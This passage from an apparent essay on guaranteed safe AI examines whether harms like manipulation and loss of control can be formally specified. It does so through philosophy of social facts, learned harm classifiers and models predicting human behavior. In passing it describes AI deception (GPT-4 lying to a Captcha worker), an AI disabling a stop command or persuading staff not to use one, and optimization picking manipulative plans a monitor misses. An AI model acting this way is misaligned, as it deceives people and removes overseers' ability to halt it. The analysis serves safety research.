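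Supporters reply that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so other people can inspect them. One defender contrasts this with training an AI system on a written constitution, where it is unclear how the text translates into behavior. Supporters would also add a runtime monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious system when they diverge.

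The reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects world models merely because they contain assumptions. If the model assumes that at most 5 percent of depositors act on a message within an hour, a regulator can compare that figure with records of past bank runs and ask for a new proof that assumes 10 percent. But the reply shows only that other approaches have assumptions too. Guaranteed safe AI promises a quantitative guarantee, which requires a known limit on how wrong the assumptions might be, and writing them down does not provide that limit. A monitor may also react too late, because no backup system can make people forget a message they have read. By the time withdrawals visibly exceed the forecast, 200 people may already be standing in the queue.

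Hatfield-Dodds has also complained that supporters of guaranteed safe AI describe closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He grants that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint seems fair for social harms, because success with power grids would not show that anyone can model how a reader will respond to a text.

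Some people who consider AI extremely dangerous also doubt that we can realistically demand proof of its safety. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a companion page to a book that warns of human extinction, answers no and treats proof as an unrealistic standard.

Even a physical specification can be hard to write precisely. Hatfield-Dodds has bet a supporter $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody will produce, by the end of 2026, a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be mechanically picked. While they were settling the terms, an onlooker asked them to define picking, and suggested that it should not include a robot arm taking the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Critics therefore cannot claim that only social harms are hard to specify as intended. But people who examine an opened lock will usually agree on what happened to it, while they may disagree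 about whether a message was manipulative.

### What faster proofs change

As his fourth limitation, Dickson predicted that major help from AI would arrive only with superintelligence, "if it comes at all". He accepted that AI would probably speed up theorem proving, but he expected the main difficulties to lie in modeling and specification. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on such problems, and he saw no reason to think that AI systems at their level would make major progress on them soon.

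AI has since transformed theorem proving. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it the next day. An OpenAI model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, putting that proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

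Software verification has changed as well. The seL4 microkernel has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one set of features took its developers about a person-year of further proof work. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes how he moved from formal proof to randomized testing because proofs took so much work. He found the AI models of late 2025 so much better at formal proof that he has returned to it, with ARIA funding.

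Dickson's forecast was wrong for cybersecurity, where AI-written proofs already rule out some flaws in widely used software. His argument from expert effort also looks weak, since mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. But his view that specification and modeling are the main difficulties has held up much better.

The Riemann proof had the advantage of a settled definition. Eight days before its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such a proof, and Torres lists first whether the formal statement matches the informal one. The hypothesis is short enough for people to check this. It states that for every complex number s,

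if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians agree on what every term in that sentence means. No definition of manipulation has comparable agreement behind it.

Even ordinary software rarely comes with such a clear statement. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) prepared formal specifications for 500 real problems in software projects. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85 percent of the problems unaided and 95 percent when given a correct specification. When it had to write its own specifications, it did no better than unaided, and only 56 percent of them passed an audit. The faulty ones usually constrained only part of the required behavior.

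One of the problems concerned a plotting program that cut off part of a chart. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side to touch an outermost point. Without the second requirement, a program could draw a frame far larger than the points require and still pass the proof checker. Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

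*Vero* (2026) tested AI agents on whole software projects. The agents received the specifications in advance, and GPT-5.5 satisfied about 87 percent of them. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that turning informal intentions into specifications is the key challenge and will determine whether AI makes software more reliable "or merely more abundant".

AI is beginning to help with specifications too. *Specula* (2026) describes a fully autonomous system that writes formal specifications for system software and checks the software against them. The paper reports that the technique is reliable even though the AI agents it uses often are not. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to turn programming problems written in ordinary language into formal specifications. In both cases, a draft can be compared with something fairly definite, such as existing code or a stated programming problem.

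A similar process might improve definitions of social harms. An AI system could take a draft definition of manipulation, find a conversation that the definition permits but that people consider manipulative, and ask them to revise the definition. Fast proving would make each round faster. But people would have to agree on which examples are manipulative, and they might well disagree about a charity appeal built around a distressing photograph. Ammann notes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, and wants the people affected to help make those choices. Proving what follows from a choice doesn't make it legitimate.

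Faster proofs can also expose flaws in a model. The Navier–Stokes proof exposed one in a model that engineers use constantly. As Scientific American explained, the equations sometimes make a fluid's speed infinite, which is impossible in nature. The proof showed that the equations imply this, but people needed independent knowledge of real fluids to recognize it as a flaw.

With a model of the depositors, a fast prover could work through many more combinations of messages, rumors and family phone calls, but it could not show whether real depositors behave as the model describes. In mathematics, an AI system can submit repeated attempts to a proof checker, which shows whether each one succeeded. A model of a bank run has to be compared with what depositors do in real bank runs, which are rare.

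## Whether social facts can be defined by physical states

A verifier with a perfect forecast of every atom in the bank could tell whether an AI system had manipulated anyone only if somebody had first defined which arrangements of atoms count as manipulation. A safety specification for social harms would need physical definitions of this kind, and philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether they exist for money, beliefs and institutions.

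### Supervenience without a definition

People on both sides of the dispute can accept that social facts supervene on physical ones. Carroll holds that the whole everyday world supervenes on the physical. Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind by applying it to mental events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains. Supervenience implies that a manipulative conversation must differ physically somewhere from an innocent one.

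Supervenience ensures that a physical definition of manipulation exists, but only in a thin sense. Under that definition, a complete physical history is manipulative exactly when it belongs to the set of all such histories in which manipulation occurs. Nobody could use this definition, because deciding which histories belong in the set requires already knowing what manipulation is. The set may also have no description shorter than a list of its members.

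That problem is common even in a world of ten on-off switches, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Each predicate picks out a set of those states, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ predicates. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so they can define less than one predicate in 16 million. Nearly every predicate needs a definition about as long as the 1,024-bit table that lists whether it applies to each state.

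This doesn't prove that manipulation lacks a short definition. Some properties have one, such as "at least three switches are on." People learn the word "manipulation" from a limited number of examples and apply it with brains of limited size, so their use of the word must have some finite description. But that description might amount to a copy of the relevant parts of many brains, which nobody could write down or check.

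### Wampum, dollar bills and checks

The best-known argument that physics cannot define social kinds is about money. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, asked what it would take to reduce economics to physics, using Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives out good. Suppose an economic law holds that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. A reduction needs physical kinds P₁ and P₂ such that

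S₁ ↔ P₁, S₂ ↔ P₂, and P₁ → P₂,

where the last formula is a law of physics. The two double arrows are bridge laws, which match each economic kind to a physical one.

Fodor doubted that "monetary exchange" has a counterpart in physics. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a check. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or" whose items have nothing physical in common. Philosophers call this variety of physical forms multiple realizability. Fodor accepted that every exchange is a physical event, and even that an immortal "econophysicist" might, at the end of history, compile a list that matched every exchange that had taken place. But the list would not be a law, because a law must also cover every exchange that could have taken place.

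This argument is weaker against a safety specification than against a scientific law, because a verifier can work with a messy list as easily as with a natural kind. The specification for a single bank could define a withdrawal as a transfer in the app, cash over the counter, a card payment or a check. But such a list can be incomplete, which is the weakness Fodor found in the econophysicist's list. A list of payment methods from 1974 would not include a phone app, and a guarantee about a capable AI system has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, including any that the system invents to get around the list.

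Fodor presented these as strong reasons but not as a proof, because a physical kind could in principle turn out to match money. He thought such a match would be an accident "on a cosmic scale".

### Beliefs and institutions

Davidson reached a similar conclusion about beliefs, desires and intentions in "Mental Events" (1970). He started from three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
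- Strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, cover every case of cause and effect.
- No strict laws connect mental events, described as mental, with anything else.

The principles seem to conflict. If rain causes someone to believe that it is raining, a strict law must cover the case, but the third principle rules out a strict law that mentions the belief. Davidson resolved this by arguing that the belief must also have a physical description, and that the strict law applies to it under that description. On this view, each belief is a physical event, although no exact rule links kinds of belief to kinds of physical event.

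Davidson defended the third principle by appealing to how people explain actions. A person who moves a hand through the air may be waving, swatting a fly or relieving a cramp, depending on the reason that caused the movement. To identify the reason, an observer has to make sense of the person's beliefs and aims as a whole. A depositor in line at the bank may believe the bank is failing or may want to deposit a check, and the observer decides which by asking which would be reasonable given everything else the depositor thinks. Davidson held that physics has no counterpart to this standard of reasonableness.

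The third principle is the weakest part of the argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Davidson's reasons for it "loose ruminations". The principle also denies only that there are "strict deterministic laws", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes it. A specification that allows a small probability of error could therefore use a correlation between brain states and beliefs that occasionally fails, provided its failure rate is known.

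Institutions depend on the beliefs of many people at once. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, compares them with beaver dams, which also result from collective activity and serve a function. A dam holds back water because of its shape and materials, but a banknote buys bread only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. His general formula is "X counts as Y in C". *Institutions* (2000), a chapter on Searle's work, puts it more plainly, saying that a group gives X the status Y in context C.

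At the bank, X might be a change in the ledger, Y a withdrawal, and C the conditions under which the bank, its customers and the courts treat the change as a withdrawal. Physics can describe X. C is harder to define physically because it includes what people accept, so its definition would need a physical definition of their attitudes.

Searle held that money always needs some physical realization, even if it is only a blip on a computer disk. In a published exchange with him, *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher Barry Smith replied that nobody can buy anything with a blip. On Smith's view, the blip represents money, just as a blip could represent gold bars in a safe. A verifier that reads the bank's memory is therefore reading a record, and its result is correct only if that record matches what the bank owes. Banks work hard to keep the two in agreement, so the record is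 usually accurate. But if a software fault erases a line of the ledger, the bank still owes that depositor the money.

### Surroundings and history

A more ambitious physical definition might try to specify people's beliefs by the states of their brains. Two thought experiments suggest that this would not be enough. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the composition of water, a person on Earth and a twin on that planet could have been alike inside in every relevant way. But the word "water" referred to H₂O when the person on Earth used it and to XYZ when the twin did.

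Tyler Burge extended the point to how other people use words in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). A patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and personal history, in a community whose doctors also use the word "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. There he has a different belief, which may well be true.

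Safety specifications face the same difficulty. Suppose two towns each have a bank called First National, and a depositor in each town receives the message "First National cannot pay its depositors". The two depositors have very similar brains. In one town the message is true and a useful warning, but in the other it is false, and a depositor who acts on it pays a penalty for closing an account early. The physical difference that matters is in the two banks' books, which neither depositor has seen.

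Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a simpler example. An AI system tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. As with the chatbot's reply about branch closures, the harm depends on the context as well as the words.

None of this refutes supervenience, because a social difference always comes with a physical difference somewhere. But that difference may be in another building, in the past, or in how a community uses a word. A physical definition of a harm may therefore have to describe far more than the people harmed.

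### Three harms in pairs

The harms at issue can be tested against these arguments by varying the physical event and the harm separately.

| | Physically close, but different in harm | Physically unlike, but the same harm |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | An AI adviser writes "Move your savings today." One adviser has concluded that the bank is failing. The other has learned that fear earns its operator a commission. | A forged letter from a regulator, and a news feed that hides every reassuring report about the bank. |
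| Loss of control | An AI system runs all night. At one site the staff could stop it but choose not to. At the other, a one-digit change to a stored password means that a stop command would fail. | The changed password, and months of persuasion that leave the staff unable to bring themselves to use a working stop command. |
| Bank withdrawal | One customer taps "withdraw" in the bank's app. A trainee taps the same button in a practice copy. | A tap on a phone, and a teller who hands banknotes across a counter. |

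The two cases in the manipulation pair have the same text but differ in why the adviser produced it. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, classifies lies in much the same way. It counts GPT-4 as strategically deceptive for lying to a hired worker to get past a Captcha, a test meant to keep out machines, but it doesn't count a pathological liar whose lies serve no consistent goal.

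*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applies a similar rule to an act with fatal consequences. In one of its tests, an AI assistant can enter an override code that blocks an emergency call, and if it does, the person in danger dies. The grading rule counts entering the code as harmful if the assistant understood what the code did, but not if it thought the code would send help. The death is equally bad either way and only the blame differs, so a specification could forbid the outcome. Manipulation is harder to separate from the reasons behind it, because honest advice and a manipulative message can lead a depositor to make the same transfer.

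Loss of control depends on what would happen if someone gave a stop command, so a record of a night when nobody gave one cannot show whether control was lost. Engineers can still define part of this harm in digital terms by specifying that a valid stop command always halts the machine. They could detect the changed password that way, but not the staff who are now afraid to use a command that works. A withdrawal is the easiest of the three to define, because the bank keeps an official ledger and can label its practice system. Whether conditions like these can replace social definitions altogether depends on how much harm they miss.

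### Harm compared with an alternative

Some researchers define harm in terms of cause and effect, without listing the physical forms it can take. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that any definition based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some scenarios. For example, two patients might die after the same treatment when only one of them would have lived without it. Judging whether the treatment harmed a patient requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

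Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of this kind in an appendix to their paper. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which represents what is normal there. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. For example, suppose a message prompts a depositor to close an account early and pay a fee, an outcome with a utility of 0.7, and sending no message would have led to an outcome with a utility of 0.8. The message caused harm if the default is 0.75 but not if it is 0.65, even though the physical events are the same in both cases.

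A good enough physical model might help with part of this definition by calculating what would have happened if the AI system had stayed silent. But someone still has to supply the utilities and the default, and to choose silence as the comparison when a calm message or a call from a bank clerk might be just as reasonable. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and describe applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

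*Quantifying Harm* (2022) cites the view that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble", and points out that even a satisfactory definition of harm to one person would not settle how to add up harms to many. Taking one dollar from each of 1,000 depositors moves as much money as taking 1,000 dollars from a single depositor, but many people would not consider the two equally harmful.

### What temperature has that manipulation lacks

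Multiple realizability does not by itself rule out a physical definition, because temperature is also multiply realizable. In a gas, temperature reflects how fast the molecules move, while in a crystal it reflects how strongly the atoms vibrate around fixed positions. The radiation inside an empty oven also has a temperature, although it contains no atoms. Even so, Fodor himself cites the molecular theory of heat as a success of reduction.

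That theory succeeds because a single definition covers every case. Physicists define the temperature T of a body by

1/T = ∂S/∂E,

where E is the body's energy, S is its entropy, and its volume and number of particles stay fixed. Entropy is a constant times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that the body could be in, given its energy and the other quantities that physicists control. Now let a small amount of energy dE pass from body 2 to body 1. Their total entropy changes by

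(1/T₁ − 1/T₂) dE,

which is positive if body 2 is hotter. Total entropy almost never falls in a large isolated system, so energy flows from the hotter body to the colder one. The derivation does not depend on what either body is made of.

Nobody has found a quantity that does the same for manipulation. The forged letter and the filtered news feed both bypass a person's judgment, but there is no accepted way to calculate this from the positions and energies of particles. Two calibrated thermometers made of different materials agree within a known error, but no instrument can settle a disagreement about whether a charity appeal is manipulative. History and reasons are also central to manipulation, while a body's temperature does not depend on how the body became hot or what anyone thinks about it. Physicists also know when temperature stops applying. Just after someone strikes a match in a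 cold room, for instance, the air has no single temperature.

Other replies to Fodor and Davidson try to avoid relying on a common physical quantity. In "Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction" (1992), Jaegwon Kim argued for reducing a kind separately in each sort of system that has it. Scientists might identify pain in humans with one physical state and pain in reptiles with another, and stop treating pain in general as a scientific kind. Similarly, the word "jade" covers two different minerals. Fodor answered Kim by asking why, in that case, there is anything except physics. Loewer takes up that question in *Why is there anything except physics?* (2009).

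Local reduction works well for the bank, whose engineers could define a withdrawal for the current version of its software and update the definition when the software changes. For manipulation, a definition may apply to only one person on one day, because the same sentence can frighten a depositor who lost money in an earlier bank failure and amuse one who did not.

David Lewis proposed defining mental states by their typical causes and effects, most fully in "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972). On this approach, the belief that a bank is failing is whatever state is typically caused by bad news about the bank and, combined with a wish to keep one's savings, typically causes a withdrawal. Physical science can then investigate which brain state plays that role. Engineers would find this the most useful of the philosophical replies, because they could give a world model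 a variable for the belief without knowing which brain state it is. But the definition describes only what typically happens, and a guarantee would have to account for how often exceptions occur. A definition of manipulation would also have to separate influence that bypasses a person's judgment from influence that works through it, even though a good teacher and a swindler may both change someone's mind with a vivid story.

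In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that beliefs can be real without exactly matching physical states. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A five-cell shape called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so an observer who tracks gliders can predict the grid with much less work than one who calculates every cell. Dennett counted a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description than a full list of cells, even if that description contains some errors.

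Manipulation could easily be a real pattern in this sense, since people recognize it and can often predict that the victim will later feel cheated. Dennett's account therefore answers the objection that a harm must be unreal or arbitrary if it has no name in physics. The account is less helpful to a verifier, because a pattern can be excellent for prediction and still have a few exceptions that an adversary can exploit.

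### A neural network as the definition

If people can recognize manipulation but cannot define it, engineers might train a neural network to recognize it too. Dalrymple and colleagues include this option in their scale of safety specifications, which runs from 0 to 7 and is separate from their scale of world models. At level 4, people write the overall rule in logic, and neural components supply the meaning of some of its terms by linking human concepts to physical states. Nobody has to understand how these "uninterpreted" components work. Level 3 covers only limited properties that people can write by hand, while level 7 specifies everything humans might want in every context.

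For the bank, a network N might read a record of an AI system's dealings with a depositor and return a score between 0 and 1, with high scores for manipulation. The specification could then require N < 0.1. Whatever the network does, the rules of probability give

P(manipulation) ≤ P(N ≥ 0.1) + P(manipulation and N < 0.1).

The verifier can try to bound the probability, under the world model, that the network's score reaches 0.1, but it cannot bound the probability that the network misses manipulation. That depends on how well the network's scores match human judgment, which has to be estimated from examples that people have labeled. The guarantee therefore combines a proof about the network with an estimate of its accuracy.

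People may agree well enough to provide such labels. *SEAM* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, defines harm by whether a careful human reader would judge that an action harms the person it is for. For an instruction I and a series of screens o₁ to oₙ, its tasks satisfy

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

For example, one page might mention a user's allergy, and another might list the allergen among the ingredients of a meal the user has asked the agent to order. Neither page is harmful by itself, but ordering the meal could harm the user. On a sample of 36 such problems, two annotators refused to carry out the harmful versions as asked in all 144 judgments, and completed the harmless versions in 71 of 72. This is a good sign for learned predicates, at least where a case has a clear answer and the annotators see all the relevant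 facts.

A deployed network often won't receive all the facts. If N receives only the text of a conversation, it cannot distinguish the honest adviser from the one that profits from fear, however much text it trains on. The world model would have to represent whatever else N needs, such as the adviser's reasoning and the state of the bank. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could even refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. That would be a sensible target for the network, but the world model would then have to describe those humans too.

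The estimate of N's accuracy can also fail once an AI system searches for plans that N accepts. Suppose testers run N on 3,000 manipulative records and it detects every one. They can then be 95 percent confident that it misses at most about 0.1 percent of manipulative records drawn in the same way. Now suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 plans for persuading customers to switch banks, and N wrongly accepts ten manipulative ones. An accepted plan chosen at random would rarely be manipulative. But if manipulation works better than honest persuasion, those ten plans are the most effective, and a system that picks the most effective accepted plan will always choose one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a reason why specifications for capable AI systems may need to be highly accurate.

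A level 4 specification therefore links a social concept to physical states, but whether the link is right depends on people's judgments, not on physics. A proof about N is still useful if N errs on the side of caution, for instance by rejecting every urgent message about savings. The bank would then lose some useful warnings, and it would still have to show that nothing manipulative gets through in other forms.

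### Young's theorem

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, has argued that no specification of harm can ever be complete, whatever method produces it. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, treats the truth about harm as a random variable O and the AI system's specification as another random variable, I. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once the specification is known. If H(O) > 0, the theorem asserts that

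I(O; I) < H(O),

however much data or computing power the system has.

The theorem first appeared in a January 2025 paper. By January 2026, a revision had replaced that text with a different paper, Young's *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, which is about how to tell a deceptive AI system from one that has misunderstood its goal. For the theorem's argument, this report therefore has to rely on the original text and a short October 2025 restatement.

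The original proof has two steps. It begins with the claim that O, as something external to the formal system, contains information that is absent from I. It then concludes that I cannot account for all the uncertainty in O. A standard identity shows how close the two steps are:

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I),

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains when I is known. The theorem is true exactly when H(O | I) is greater than zero. But "O contains information that is absent from I" means just that. The proof assumes its conclusion in words and then restates it in symbols.

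The restatement appeals to the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing evidence cannot add information about its source. If a specification I comes from evidence D about harm, then

I(O; I) ≤ I(O; D) ≤ H(O).

This allows equality, so it does not yield the strict inequality Young needs. Young even writes ≤ in one passage of the original paper. For a counterexample, let O be whether more than 300 depositors withdraw today, which is uncertain and external to the AI system, and let I be the result of an accurate count. Then I(O; I) = H(O), so the count provides all the information about O. To exclude such cases, Young has to assume that harm is unlike a count, which is the point in dispute.

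A weaker theorem still holds. Let O be people's judgments of harm, and let X be all the information about a case that a specification may use, so that the specification is some rule I = f(X). Applying a rule to X cannot add information about O, so H(O | I) ≥ H(O | X). If people's judgments still vary when X is known, no rule based on X can fully determine them.

Suppose that, out of 100 conversations, everyone calls 40 manipulative and 40 harmless, and people split evenly on the other 20. Let O be a randomly chosen person's verdict on a randomly chosen conversation. The entropy H(O) is 1 bit, and knowing the conversation still leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty on average. A rule based only on the conversation can therefore capture at most 80 percent of the information in O. Young's plan to measure disagreement among annotators could provide real numbers for a calculation like this.

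Even the weaker theorem does not show that physics leaves harm undefined. If X included the entire physical world, including the judges and their brains, supervenience would make H(O | X) equal to zero. Every specification includes less than that, so the limit applies to all of them, and its size will vary from one harm to another. Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

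An incomplete specification can also be safe. One rule might forbid only the 40 conversations that everyone calls manipulative, while a more cautious rule also forbids the 20 disputed ones. Young proposes measuring how well a specification captures harm by the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), which is about 0.61 for both rules. But the cautious rule allows only conversations that nobody considers manipulative, while the other also allows the 20 that half the people object to.

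## Whether models of human behavior can support a numerical guarantee

The bank's specification avoids most problems of definition, because anyone can check whether more than 300 depositors withdrew. But before the AI system sends its messages, a verifier has to predict how many will withdraw. There is no practical way to calculate this from physics, so the verifier has to use models built from observations of people. A numerical guarantee also requires knowing how wrong those models can be.

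### How small the error has to be

The rule that Dalrymple and colleagues give for imperfect world models sets a demanding standard. An error probability ε of 0.001 per step would be remarkably good for a model of human behavior, but after 1,000 steps the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ is only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The real system may well do better than this, but nothing better is guaranteed. To keep the bound at 99 percent over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001.

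A numerical guarantee also requires evidence that ε is that small. If a model makes no serious error in N independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a serious error. Engineers can run that many tests on a processor quickly, but researchers can't stage that many banking scares to test a model of human behavior.

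More reliable hardware doesn't make up for an unreliable model of human behavior. If a bank's computers fail with probability at most one in a billion and the model of its depositors fails with probability at most one in a hundred, the bound on the probability that either fails is still about one in a hundred.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by adding a backup. Two sensors that each fail once in 100 uses will both fail only once in 10,000, provided that their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues state this condition, which is hard to meet with models of people. Two models that learned from the same experiments will probably miss the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

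### Predicting what one person will do

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well data can predict individual lives, and the predictions were poor. Salganik and colleagues, who reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams used them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. For families whose outcomes the teams had not seen, the best predictions explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and only about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

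That challenge asked for predictions six years ahead, and its entrants did not have today's language models. Choices in a laboratory are easier to predict. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices. They held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

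The measure of error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, while specialized psychological models scored 0.56. Since e^(−0.44) ≈ 0.64 and e^(−0.56) ≈ 0.57, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models. Centaur also did better than a specialized model on an experiment with three options, although none of the experiments of that type in its training had exactly three.

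Some of the remaining error is probably noise that no model could remove, because people are inconsistent. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes an earlier project that built AI agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to a social survey 85 percent as often as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

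However, a guarantee only requires a model's probabilities to be right in the situations the guarantee covers. If each depositor really has a 20 percent chance of withdrawing, a model that gives this probability is correct even though it can't predict who will withdraw. Centaur's critics have found reasons to doubt that its probabilities are right in the situations a guarantee would cover.

### Where Centaur goes wrong

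Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions participants received. On four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialized models did. When they kept only the sequence of past choices, Centaur still predicted better on two of the four tasks. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* similarly concludes that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in what people chose before.

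Later work partly answers this criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then replaced the content of what participants saw and of the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed about 76 percent of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Past choices alone therefore cannot explain the models' success. Liu and Ding also found that Centaur did best with the full original text.

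But Oh and Gobet found a different weakness. The eight models they compared most closely had errors between 0.51 and 0.54 on new participants in familiar experiments, and between 0.79 and 1.03 on 18 unfamiliar experiments. Ordinary language models also did worse on the unfamiliar experiments, so those were harder in themselves. Even so, all fourteen trained models beat the best ordinary one on familiar experiments, while only three did on unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that estimates from such models are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in the training data and "unvalidated beyond them". An estimate of how frightened depositors would respond to a message from a capable AI system would therefore be unvalidated, because that situation is very different from those experiments.

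A model can also predict people's choices well one step at a time and still simulate people badly. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options gives a reward more often for 50 rounds, and then the other does. Players usually switch a few rounds after the change. A model that predicts everyone will repeat their last choice gets nearly every round right, but a simulated player who follows that rule never switches. Centaur predicted individual rounds well, but when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. The paper compared Centaur's play with that of a standard learning model, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

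For another game, both groups used human data but reached different conclusions. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing unaided, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the way people's play changed with the number of rounds left. Both findings can be correct, because similar average scores can result from different behavior from round to round.

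A model that predicts each depositor will do tomorrow what they did today would be right on almost every day in a bank's history, but it would fail to predict a run.

Imperfect simulators can still be useful for choosing between theories. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search for theories of how people choose between two products, with Centaur simulating the participants. They then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The better of the two final theories had a mean squared error of 0.021 in predicting the share of people who would choose a product, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the textbook theories that the search started from. Jagadish and colleagues explain that choosing between theories demands less of a simulator than estimating behavior does, because the simulator needs to get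 only the differences between the theories right.

A verifier needs the more demanding kind of accuracy. A mean squared error of 0.021 corresponds to a typical error of about 14 percentage points, since √0.021 ≈ 0.14. At a bank with 1,000 depositors, that is about 140 people. If the model predicted 200 withdrawals, the true number could easily be above 300.

### Forecasting the average effect of a message

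Average responses are much easier to forecast than individual ones. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had the language model GPT-4 simulate the participants, and the simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The model did about as well as pooled human forecasts.

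A high correlation means that the model ranks effects well, but it can still get their size wrong. If every prediction were exactly twice the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. With this error, the verifier would overestimate the withdrawals caused by a frightening message, which errs on the safe side, but it would also overestimate how much a reassuring message calms people, which is dangerous.

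Newer models also estimate the size of effects well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) compared language models' forecasts, based on the published plans of economic studies, with results that appeared after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome varies from person to person). Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for always predicting the average result of the other papers.

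The models also produced good estimates of their own uncertainty. Each of the six gave a range meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of them, the range contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors.

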